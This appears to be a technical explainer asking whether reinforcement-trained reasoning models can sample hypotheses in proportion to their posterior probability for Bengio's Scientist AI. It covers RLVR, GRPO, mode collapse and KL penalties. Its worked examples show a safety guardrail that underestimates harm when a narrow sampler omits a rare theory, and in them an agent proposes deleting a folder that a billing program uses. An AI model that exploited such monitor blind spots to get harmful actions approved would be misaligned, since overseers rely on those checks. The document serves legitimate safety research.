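# Can Reinforcement-Trained Reasoning Models Sample Hypotheses in Proportion to Their Probability for a Scientist AI?

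## Background: Scientist AI and reinforcement-trained reasoning models

A Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would explain what it observes and report how probable things are, without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in the world. The system would answer questions by averaging over many competing explanations of the same evidence, each weighted by its probability. It therefore needs a hypothesis sampler, a component that generates candidate explanations. In the 2025 design, the sampler generates each explanation with a frequency proportional to its probability.

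Large language models are the obvious candidates for that job, and the strongest of them are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But that training rewards correct answers, and a model can get better at producing those without getting better at proposing explanations in proportion to their probability. Understanding how the two aims differ requires knowing how a language model produces text, what reinforcement learning does to it, and a little probability theory.

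### Language models as probability distributions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt *x* and the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response *y*:

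$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, though no one could write that distribution out. Asking the same question ten times draws ten samples from it.

A setting called temperature changes the probabilities used to draw each token. The program raises every token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, then *T* = 0.5 turns them into about 0.94 and 0.06, while *T* = 2 turns them into about 0.67 and 0.33. As *T* approaches zero, the program takes the most probable token every time. Because temperature works token by token, it is an imprecise way to change the balance between whole explanations. A higher setting makes the probabilities of two theories more equal, but it does the same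 to the probabilities of a right and a wrong digit halfway through a calculation.

A model asked why the lawn is wet might answer "it rained overnight", "there was a shower in the night", or "the sprinkler was on". The first two answers give the same explanation in different words. Each explanation is a *mode*, a separate region of high probability, and the model's probability for an explanation is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of wording it. Bengio and colleagues picture a landscape in which each position is a theory, the altitude is its probability, and the mountains are the modes.

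### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result, often called a base model, can already solve some problems. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more common. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, give the standard formal picture: the prompt plus the tokens so far is the state, the next token is the action, and training adjusts the network to maximize the expected reward. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token before the last earns zero and the complete response earns a single score *R*(*x*, *y*), so the objective reduces to

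$$J = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x, y)]$$

where the average runs over responses that the model itself samples.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the score. A program compares the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, for instance, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One round on one problem goes like this:

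1. The model samples a group of responses to the same problem, say eight.
2. A program checks each response and gives it 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two of the eight are correct.
3. The algorithm scores each response against its group, by subtracting the group's average reward (here 0.25) and dividing by the group's standard deviation (here 0.43). Each correct response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
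4. An update to the network's weights pushes up the probability of the tokens in the responses with positive scores and pushes down the probability of the tokens in the others.

Training repeats this over a large set of problems. If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing in that round. Each response gets a single score that applies to all its tokens, so a correct answer reached through a muddled argument gets the same score as one reached through a clean argument. The original form of GRPO also penalizes drift from the *reference model*, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Some later recipes omit this penalty.

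Researchers have repeatedly found that RLVR narrows the range of a model's outputs, and Pan and colleagues list "diversity collapse" among the challenges of RLVR. Studies of this narrowing mostly measure output entropy and pass@k.

Output entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible outputs. A model that gives four answers with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If it gives one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. The result depends on what counts as an output. Many studies compute entropy over the next token and average it along the response. By that measure, a model that words a single theory in a hundred ways can have high entropy even though its entropy over theories is zero.

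Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A model that returns the same wrong answer every time has a pass@k of zero, however large *k* is. Pass@k at large *k* therefore measures whether the model can produce a correct answer when sampled repeatedly. It is a poor measure of how often the model produces one, and it doesn't measure whether that frequency is right.

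### Posteriors and amortized inference

The right frequency, for a Scientist AI, comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})}{P(\text{data})}$$

The *prior*, P(theory), is the theory's probability before the data arrive. The *likelihood*, P(data | theory), is how probable the data would be if the theory were true. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the theories sum to one, is the *posterior*.

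Suppose, in the wet lawn example, that we also observe that the street beside the lawn is dry, and that only two theories are possible. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of a wet lawn and a dry street | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained overnight | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| The sprinkler was on | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.75 |

Rain was initially more probable than the sprinkler. The dry street made the sprinkler the more probable explanation but did not rule rain out. A sampler that follows this posterior proposes the sprinkler three times in four and rain one time in four.

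The minority theory still matters for prediction. Suppose the neighbor's lawn would be wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if the sprinkler was on. Averaging over both theories with their posterior weights gives the *posterior predictive*, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Someone who kept only the leading theory would predict 0.10, a third of that value, and would be too confident that the lawn is dry.

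Bengio and colleagues choose a prior that favors short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. Long theories remain plausible only if they fit the data much better than short ones. What counts as short depends on the language used to describe theories, and the 2025 paper leaves open which language to use.

The arithmetic is trivial with two theories, but with real data the rescaling step requires a sum over every possible explanation, and there are far too many to add up. Even for wet grass, as the same paper points out, it is easy to say how probable wetness is given rain but much harder to say how probable rain is given wetness, because one has to account for snow, sleet, sprinklers, all their combinations, and any causes nobody has listed. Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older family of methods, moves from one theory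 to a similar one and can take very long to get from one mode to another.

*Amortized inference* moves the computation into training. Developers train a network once, over many queries, so that it can then quickly produce approximate posterior samples or probabilities for any new query. This training is hard because it begins with a formula for scoring proposed theories, prior times likelihood, rather than with correct samples to imitate. If the network never generates a theory from some mode, it gets no direct signal that the mode exists and can find it only by generalizing from the modes it has already visited. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and they concede that no practical amount of computing guarantees success.

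### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed Scientist AI with twelve coauthors in February 2025. They argued that dangerous agency requires a combination of intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Reinforcement learning and the imitation of human text can both instill goals that nobody intended, so they proposed an intelligent system that has no goals and can act only by reporting probabilities. A *world model* would sample causal theories from the posterior, and an *inference machine* would turn them into posterior predictive answers. Besides helping scientists, such a system could act as a guardrail for an AI agent, blocking any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it. LawZero grew out of Mila, the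 Quebec AI institute that he also founded, and started with $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Canada and Germany have since backed it with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

In July 2026 LawZero published a formal version of the design, which its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls a new mathematical framework. The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), centers the system on a Predictor, a network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. A separate Explainer proposes other statements to consider in reaching that probability. Language models also compute probabilities, but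 LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that these concern how a sequence of tokens is likely to continue, not whether a claim is true. The Predictor's training objective reaches its minimum only at the Bayesian posterior. No part of the training signal may depend on what happens in the world once people receive the predictions, which rules out reinforcement learning toward preferred future outcomes. The main theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor, under assumptions that the paper supports with informal arguments. The work is theoretical, and a companion overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), describes the system as still under construction.

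### Where pretrained models enter

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed two plans to pursue in parallel, because nobody knows how soon dangerous agents might arrive. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses that are short and reduce uncertainty about the statement in question. They planned to reuse training methods from their work on GFlowNets, generative models that learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a given reward. The fine-tuned model would also have to learn to translate between strings of words and probabilities over logical statements, so that "it rained" and "there was a shower" count as one claim. They expected this to produce a useful guardrail, though not a perfectly reliable one.

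The long-term plan is to train a new network from scratch on the full posterior objective. Its proponents argued that this would avoid both the risks of reinforcement learning and the tendency of pretrained models to imitate people. But it would require the amortized methods to work at a scale that nobody had tried. As of 2025, researchers had used them only on specialized theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models.

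For the Predictor, the 2026 paper follows the long-term plan. Bengio and colleagues do not initialize it from a pretrained language model, because their safety guarantees assume training data that mark every record as either an established fact or something a particular source said. Ordinary pretraining text has no such marks. They allow for experiments that fine-tune a pretrained model with the new objective on marked data, and say the results could provide evidence about the approach's safety and accuracy. In their overview, Fornasiere and colleagues also start the probability-estimating network from random weights, but they hold the hypothesis generator to a looser safety standard, reasoning that a neutral estimator will evaluate its proposals.

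That makes hypothesis generation the natural place to use a pretrained model, both in the 2025 short-term plan and in a system like the 2026 one. Today's frontier models have almost always been trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Developers could use the underlying base model instead, but they would lose much of the reasoning skill that made the frontier model attractive. Can a reward-trained reasoner serve as the hypothesis sampler?

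## What a Scientist AI needs from its hypothesis sampler

What the sampler must do depends on how the rest of the system uses its samples, which differs between the two published designs. In the 2025 design, a theory's weight in the answer is its share of the samples. In the 2026 design, a separate network assigns the weights, so the sampler only has to supply the right candidates.

### Sampling frequencies as weights

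Bengio and colleagues describe the world model and the inference machine of the 2025 design without equations, but the mathematics is standard, and Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, had already set out much of it. Write θ for a theory and *D* for the data. The world model should sample from the posterior *P*(θ | *D*), which is proportional to *P*(θ) *P*(*D* | θ), and the inference machine should return the posterior predictive. For an answer *Y* to a question *X*, that is

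$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, \theta)$$

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible theory. The usual way around the problem is to draw *N* theories from the posterior and take a plain average of their predictions:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(Y \mid X, \theta_i)$$

The posterior no longer appears in the formula and affects the average only through the draws. A theory with a posterior probability of 0.2 gets about a fifth of the weight because it turns up in about a fifth of the samples. If the sampler draws from a different distribution *q*(θ), the average converges to the sum of *q*(θ) *P*(*Y* | *X*, θ) instead, and drawing more samples does not correct the error.

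The frequencies matter in training too. Bengio and colleagues want the inference machine to answer in one quick pass, so they plan to train it on synthetic data that the world model generates. If the world model's predictions were skewed, the inference machine would learn to reproduce them, even though it never samples a theory at run time.

To justify the averaging, they consider two explanations that fit the data equally well, only one of which predicts that some action is harmful. The system should report the probability of harm averaged across both. If the first explanation gives a 90% chance of harm and the second gives none, that probability is 45%. A system that has settled on one explanation reports either 90% or zero, depending on chance in training. They argue that ordinary training can lead to this because standard objectives don't penalize a learner for putting all its probability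 on one of several explanations that account for the data equally well.

Such ties are common in science. Jain and colleagues give the example of two correlated quantities, A and B. Observation alone generally can't show whether A causes B or B causes A, yet the two theories predict different things about what will happen to B if someone changes A. A method that returns a single causal model has to pick one theory arbitrarily.

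Bengio and colleagues compare the difference to that between reward maximization and reward matching. Reward maximization, the usual aim of reinforcement learning, can end at any one locally optimal strategy, while reward matching looks for all the ways to get a high reward. In Jain and colleagues' formulation, the reward for a theory is its prior times its likelihood. The posterior is that product, rescaled, so a sampler that produces theories in proportion to this reward samples exactly from the posterior. A sampler that fully maximizes the same reward returns the single most probable theory every time.

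### A guardrail with three theories

The problem with wrong frequencies is easy to see in a guardrail. In this invented example, an AI agent proposes to delete a folder of old files that nobody has opened for two months, and the guardrail's threshold for the probability of harm is 5%. Under theory A, nothing uses the folder. Under theory B, someone needs it for an annual report but keeps a copy elsewhere. Under theory C, a billing program reads it once a quarter.

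| Theory | Probability of harm if true | Posterior | Contribution to risk | Narrow sampler's frequency | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unused | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.980 | 0.0098 |
| B: annual report | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.0060 | 0.015 | 0.0003 |
| C: billing program | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.1200 | 0.005 | 0.0030 |
| Total | | 1 | **0.1310** | 1 | **0.0131** |

The correct risk is 13.1%, so the guardrail should block the deletion. Almost all of that risk comes from theory C, the least probable of the three. The narrow sampler ranks the theories in the correct order, but the system still reports a risk of 1.31%, a tenth of the correct figure, and allows the deletion.

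Drawing more samples from the narrow sampler doesn't help unless a later step reweights them. About nine in ten batches of 20 draws don't include theory C, and as the number of draws increases, the average settles at 1.31%. A faithful sampler also makes mistakes, but they become rarer as the batch grows. With 20 draws, there is about a 7% chance that it produces theory C at most once, in which case the guardrail allows the deletion. With 100 draws, the guardrail errs in fewer than one in a thousand batches.

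The proportions don't have to be perfect. If the sampler keeps A and B in their 5-to-3 ratio, the share of theory C can fall to about 6%, less than a third of what it should be, before the estimate drops below the threshold. But the amount of error that is tolerable depends on the question, and the sampler has to work for questions that nobody has asked yet. Drawing every theory equally often isn't a safe default. It gives a risk estimate of 21% here, and would still give 21% if the posterior of theory C were 2%, when the correct risk would be about 2.5% and the guardrail ought to allow the deletion.

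Bengio and colleagues also describe a stricter rule for cases where the meaning of a safety instruction is uncertain. The guardrail then raises a warning if the action could plausibly lead to harm under any reasonable interpretation. This rule depends much less on how often the sampler produces each interpretation. But the sampler must still produce a dangerous interpretation at least once, and something must establish that it is plausible enough to count.

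### Theories the sampler never produces

If the sampler had A and B in perfect proportion but never produced C, the guardrail would report 1.4%. Bengio and colleagues concede that their own sampler could fail in this way. They say that with finite computing power, training can miss a mode altogether, or it can find the mode but capture its shape badly, so that the sampler produces a theory that is roughly right but has details that don't quite fit together.

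They expect the second problem to be easier to handle. Existing techniques can estimate a trained network's error and put an interval around each probability, so the guardrail can apply a more cautious threshold. More training on synthetic examples should also narrow the interval, without new data about the world.

They offer less against missed modes. One suggestion is to give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed and score each by its prior and likelihood. This wouldn't uncover new theories, but it would keep the system from overlooking published ones. Beyond that, they rely on generalization. Jain and colleagues give the example of a landscape whose three known modes seem to lie on a grid, so a learner could guess where a fourth might be. This works only if the theories really do follow a pattern.

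A pretrained language model is attractive as a hypothesis sampler because its training text covers a great many of the theories that people have written down. Bengio and colleagues observe that such models may be well suited to generating hypotheses, because people write so much about causes and explanations. However, a model may lose this breadth during reinforcement learning.

### Choosing experiments

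Scientists also need competing theories in order to decide what to test next, and in the 2025 design this step again draws on samples from the posterior. The value of an experiment *x* is the information that its outcome *y* should give, on average, about which theory is right. Jain and colleagues write it as

$$I(y; \theta \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid \theta, x)}{P(y \mid x, D)}\right]$$

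where the average runs over theories drawn from the posterior and outcomes drawn from each theory's predictions. The ratio compares the outcome's probability under one theory with its probability under all of them together. If every theory predicts the same thing, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the experiment is worthless.

Computing this for every possible experiment would take far too long, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to estimate it. To create each training example, the system takes a candidate experiment, samples a relevant theory from the posterior, samples an outcome assuming the theory is correct, and records the logarithm of the ratio. A second network then learns to generate experiments, favoring those with a high estimated value, and people run or simulate the ones it proposes.

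In the folder example, one possible test is to search the billing program's code for the folder's name. Say the search finds a match with probability 0.9 if theory C is right and 0.1 otherwise. The search's expected information gain is 0.36 bits under the true posterior but 0.013 bits, almost thirty times less, under the narrow sampler's frequencies. The sampler's error therefore makes a test that could reveal the error look much less useful than it is.

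### When another network supplies the weights

In the 2026 design, the sampler no longer weighs hypotheses. Given a query, the Explainer proposes a small set of statements, sometimes with a structure showing how they depend on each other, and the Predictor supplies their truth values. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device", not an independent source of truth. The Predictor can also answer a query directly in a single pass, but they warn that such answers may be incoherent. They compare using the Explainer to working from a proof sketch, because checking the steps of a good sketch can justify more confidence in a conjecture than looking at the conjecture alone.

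Write *Q* for the Predictor's probabilities, *x* for the context, *y* for the statement in question, and *z* for a combination of truth values for the proposed statements. For one set of proposals, the averaged answer estimates

$$\sum_{z} Q(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum now weights each statement explicitly by *Q*(*z* | *x*) and does not include how often the Explainer proposes it. If *Q* matches the Bayesian posterior exactly, the law of total probability makes this sum equal to *Q*(*y* | *x*), whichever statements the Explainer chose. Suppose it proposes only "nothing uses the folder". The Predictor gives that statement a 50% probability, and puts the risk of harm at 1% if it is true and 25.2% if it is false, because theory C has a 40% chance in the false case. The weighted average is 13.1%, even though the Explainer never mentioned a billing program.

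A real Predictor will only approximate the posterior, so the Explainer's proposals matter. If no proposal mentions a billing program, the Predictor might put the risk of deleting a folder that is in use at 2%, and the averaged answer would drop to 1.5%. If the Explainer proposes theory C, the Predictor may assign that specific claim its correct probability of 0.2 and recover the 13.1%.

The 2026 guardrail uses such estimates to withhold a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. The same test can screen an agent's actions. If doing nothing carries a 1% risk of harm, an estimate of 1.5% for the deletion raises the log-odds by 0.4, while an estimate of 13.1% raises them by 2.7. With a threshold of 1.5, the guardrail blocks the deletion only under the second estimate.

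The Explainer also affects what the Predictor learns, because during training the Explainer selects the unobserved statements that the Predictor has to assign probabilities to. The Predictor gets no direct practice on a theory that the Explainer never selects. When a query involves a record of someone making a claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true, which guarantees a minimum of coverage. For example, if a colleague's message says that the billing program reads the folder, the Explainer must include theory C.

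Because the Predictor judges the proposals, the designers apply a looser safety standard to whatever generates them. Fornasiere and colleagues place this arrangement in a long computer science tradition of pairing a powerful, untrusted prover with a limited, trusted verifier. In their view, it doesn't matter if some of the proposed arguments are misleading or self-serving.

That is a good defense against bad arguments but a weaker one against missing arguments, which are the greater worry with a narrow sampler. A verifier can reject a faulty argument for deleting the folder, but if no argument mentions the billing program, there may be no faulty step to reject. The Predictor then has to estimate the risk correctly without help, and the Explainer exists because the Predictor often fails to do that.

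The design also relies heavily on the Predictor's weights. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether current language models, without LawZero's training, give weights that are at least consistent. Seven models received short sets of records, such as a log of equipment inspections. In separate calls, each model estimated the probability of an outcome, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. The last two should combine to give the first.

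The direct and combined answers differed on average by 0.08 in log-odds for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. The average gap was 0.26 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini, Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro all had inconsistencies that remained when the questions were reworded, though DeepSeek was exact on most items and consistently off on only a few. The gaps were largest when a claim depended on several linked sub-claims and the evidence was in words rather than numbers, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

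Going through the hidden causes did not reliably improve the answer. On the items where a model's two answers differed most, the combined answer was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, but it had the larger average error for Haiku and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's error came mainly from the probabilities it gave the causes, which are the weights in the combined answer. These comparisons rest on only 16 to 32 cases per model. Potash also named the possible causes in the questions, so the experiment tested how well models weigh candidate causes but not whether they would have proposed the right ones.

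The 2025 design requires proportional sampling, while the 2026 design requires only coverage, and these requirements can conflict. Suppose the Explainer proposes one theory at a time, the system gives each resulting answer equal weight, and the answer is 13.1% when the Explainer proposes theory C and 1.5% when it doesn't. If the Explainer proposed C in proportion to its posterior, one time in five, the average answer would be 3.8%. That is a rise of 1.4 in log-odds, which is below the trigger of 1.5, so the guardrail would allow the deletion. Proposing C every time would be better, because the Predictor already accounts for C's low probability. If the system instead pooled all the proposals into one list before weighing them, the Explainer would need to propose C only once.

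Sampling a theory at least once is a much weaker requirement than sampling it at the right frequency, but a narrow sampler can still fail to meet it. A sampler that produces theory C in one draw out of five needs 14 draws for a 95% chance of including it. At one in 20 it needs 59 draws, and at the narrow sampler's rate of one in 200 it needs 598. If training has reduced the rate to zero, the sampler will never produce C.

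## Why reward maximization concentrates probability on few answers

Reinforcement learning can drive the sampling rate of a theory toward zero even when the theory is correct. This happens partly because of the objective, the quantity that training maximizes, and partly because of how gradient updates increase it. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while W is wrong and earns 0. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives A with probability 0.30, B with probability 0.10 and W with probability 0.60.

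### Correct answers are interchangeable

Write π for the model's distribution over answers, which reinforcement learning researchers call its policy. The expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) = \pi_A + \pi_B$$

If A and B both earn a reward of 1, a model that splits its answers evenly between them has the same expected reward as one that always answers A. Every distribution over the top-scoring answers is optimal, so nothing in the objective preserves B. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the result distribution collapse. If a single output has the highest reward, the optimal model produces only that output. They also argue that better exploration would not help, because any probability on a lower-scoring output lowers expected reward.

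The problem is worse when the evidence leaves the right answer uncertain. In the wet lawn example, the sprinkler had a posterior probability of 0.75 and rain 0.25. Suppose the training data contain many mornings with this evidence, and the sprinkler was the cause on three quarters of them. A model that samples from the posterior names the right cause 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, while a model that always says "sprinkler" is right 75% of the time. Always saying "sprinkler" is now the only way to maximize the expected reward for correct answers.

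### How a small lead grows

With A and B equally good, the learning process decides what happens to them. A softmax policy gives each answer a score *z*, called a logit, and sets its probability to

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Differentiating the expected reward gives the push on each logit:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The term in parentheses is the answer's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A and B have the same advantage, 1 − *J*, but each push also contains the answer's own probability, because the model learns more from answers that it samples more often. The log-ratio of A to B is the difference of their logits, so under gradient ascent in very small steps

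$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = (1-J)(\pi_A-\pi_B)$$

Whichever correct answer is ahead pulls further ahead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version for any number of outcomes and any rewards. Solving the equations from the starting point of the example gives the following path:

| Expected reward | A | B | W | Ratio of A to B |
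|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 24 |
| 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 74 |

When the model is right 90% of the time, B is still as common as at the start. B becomes rare later, while training removes the last few errors.

In this example, the ratio's relative growth rate falls toward zero as *J* approaches 1, and the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time. Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential, but that would require a constant relative growth rate. The rate falls more slowly under GRPO, because for large groups its division by the standard deviation replaces 1 − *J* with √((1 − *J*)/*J*), which makes the rate ten times higher at *J* = 0.99.

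They also claim that the collapse does not depend on the optimization algorithm, which is too strong. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary policy gradient with natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how much it changes the distribution. With natural policy gradient, each logit changes in proportion to the advantage alone. The logits of A and B then change by the same amount, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 while the errors disappear. Natural policy gradient is too slow for most language model training, so the drift remains relevant.

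Sinha and colleagues observed the collapse in a simulated grid with four equally rewarded regions. A model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its choices. To counter this, they divide each reward by the outcome's probability.

### What a KL penalty preserves

The penalty that holds a model near its reference model usually measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with a coefficient β that sets the penalty's strength:

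$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best policy, define the tilted distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Rearranging this definition gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/πref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Substituting that for the reward in the objective leaves

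$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero if the policy equals π\* and negative otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. Korbak and colleagues state this result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof.

In the example, β = 0.1 multiplies the weight of each correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and leaves the weight of W alone:

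| Answer | Reference | Weight after tilting | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 6,608 | 0.75 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 2,203 | 0.25 |
| W (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.00007 |

The errors almost disappear, but the 3-to-1 ratio remains. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the ratio between equally rewarded answers does not depend on β, so a weaker penalty removes more errors without making B more likely relative to A.

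Whether it is good to keep the reference model's proportions between equally rewarded answers depends on the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, so they would count an optimum that keeps such an answer rare as a failure. *SAGE* (2026) likewise objects that a correct solution the reference model seldom produces stays neglected, because the reward multiplies the reference probability. A hypothesis sampler, however, should keep the reference model's proportion between two theories if that proportion was right and both deserve the same reward. If the proportion was wrong, equal rewards leave the error in place.

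*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula: if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum, which therefore cannot collapse onto a single option. That is true, but some of those probabilities can be too small to be useful. In the table, W would appear about once in 15,000 samples.

### When the optimum is the posterior

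Now let the outputs be theories instead of answers. Use the prior *P*(θ) as the reference distribution, the log-likelihood log *P*(*D* | θ) as the reward, and β = 1. The tilted distribution becomes

$$\pi^*(\theta) \propto P(\theta)\,e^{\log P(D\mid\theta)} = P(\theta)\,P(D\mid\theta)$$

which is exactly the posterior. Reinforcement learning with this reward and this penalty would, if it reached its optimum, produce the sampler that the 2025 Scientist AI design requires.

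All three choices matter, and together they give rain its correct posterior of 0.25 in the wet lawn example. Setting β to 0.1 instead raises each likelihood to the tenth power, as if the same evidence had arrived ten times independently, and the probability of rain falls below one in a billion.

Korbak and colleagues give a more general Bayesian reading, in which the pretrained model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. The term "Bayesian" can mislead here, because with an arbitrary reward the "evidence" is that an output scores well, and the resulting distribution need not match how probable each theory is given the data. For example, a check that returns 1 or 0 for the final answer doesn't compute a likelihood.

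Training for reward concentrates probability even in a sampler that starts with the correct proportions. Suppose the reference model gives the sprinkler 0.75 and rain 0.25, and developers train it on those same mornings with a reward for naming the right cause. "Sprinkler" receives an average reward of 0.75 and "rain" 0.25. At β = 0.1, this gap of 0.5 multiplies the ratio between their probabilities by e⁵, or about 148, raising it from 3 to 445. Rain's share falls from 25% to about 0.2% even if training works perfectly, because this is the optimum of the penalized objective.

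### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. For a model distribution π and a target distribution *p*, the *reverse* KL, KL(π‖*p*), averages over the model's outputs, and the *forward* KL, KL(*p*‖π), averages over outputs drawn from the target. Many authors call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes mode-seeking as "a structural property of reverse KL", and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) draws the same contrast when comparing penalties.

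GX-Chen and colleagues explain why people expect reverse KL to favor one mode, and why that intuition does not carry over to language models. Suppose someone fits a single bell curve to a target with two separate humps. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, because reverse KL heavily penalizes probability in the gap between them. Minimizing forward KL stretches the curve over both. Neither fit can be exact, because a bell curve has only one hump. A language model is flexible enough to represent many modes at once, so either divergence can reach zero, which happens only when the model matches the whole target. If the target is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, reverse KL is lowest when the model also gives A 0.75 and B 0.25.

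The usual claim is partly true of imperfect training, because the reverse KL penalty for losing a mode can be so small that training noise swamps it. A model that always answers A has a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.75), about 0.29, from that target, while its forward KL is infinite. Dropping B entirely therefore lowers *J*β by β × 0.29, which is 0.029 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.0003 at β = 0.001.

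Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, KL(πref‖π), does not solve this. The change produces a different target, which GX-Chen and colleagues derive as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the example with β = 0.1, the optimum is about 0.71 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.06 for W. The ratio of A to B is still 3, and the model makes many more errors. Minimizing the forward KL to the tilted distribution would be a different procedure again. It amounts to supervised training on samples from that distribution, which nobody has. Some methods approximate it by keeping only the model's high-reward outputs and training on those.

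### Why training departs from the tilted distribution

In practice the penalty is often weak or missing. Cui and colleagues set its coefficient to zero by default. When they added the penalty, the model's entropy stayed stable but its performance got worse. For models trained on human preferences, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. Stopping early limits how much probability minority answers lose, but it doesn't produce any particular proportion among them.

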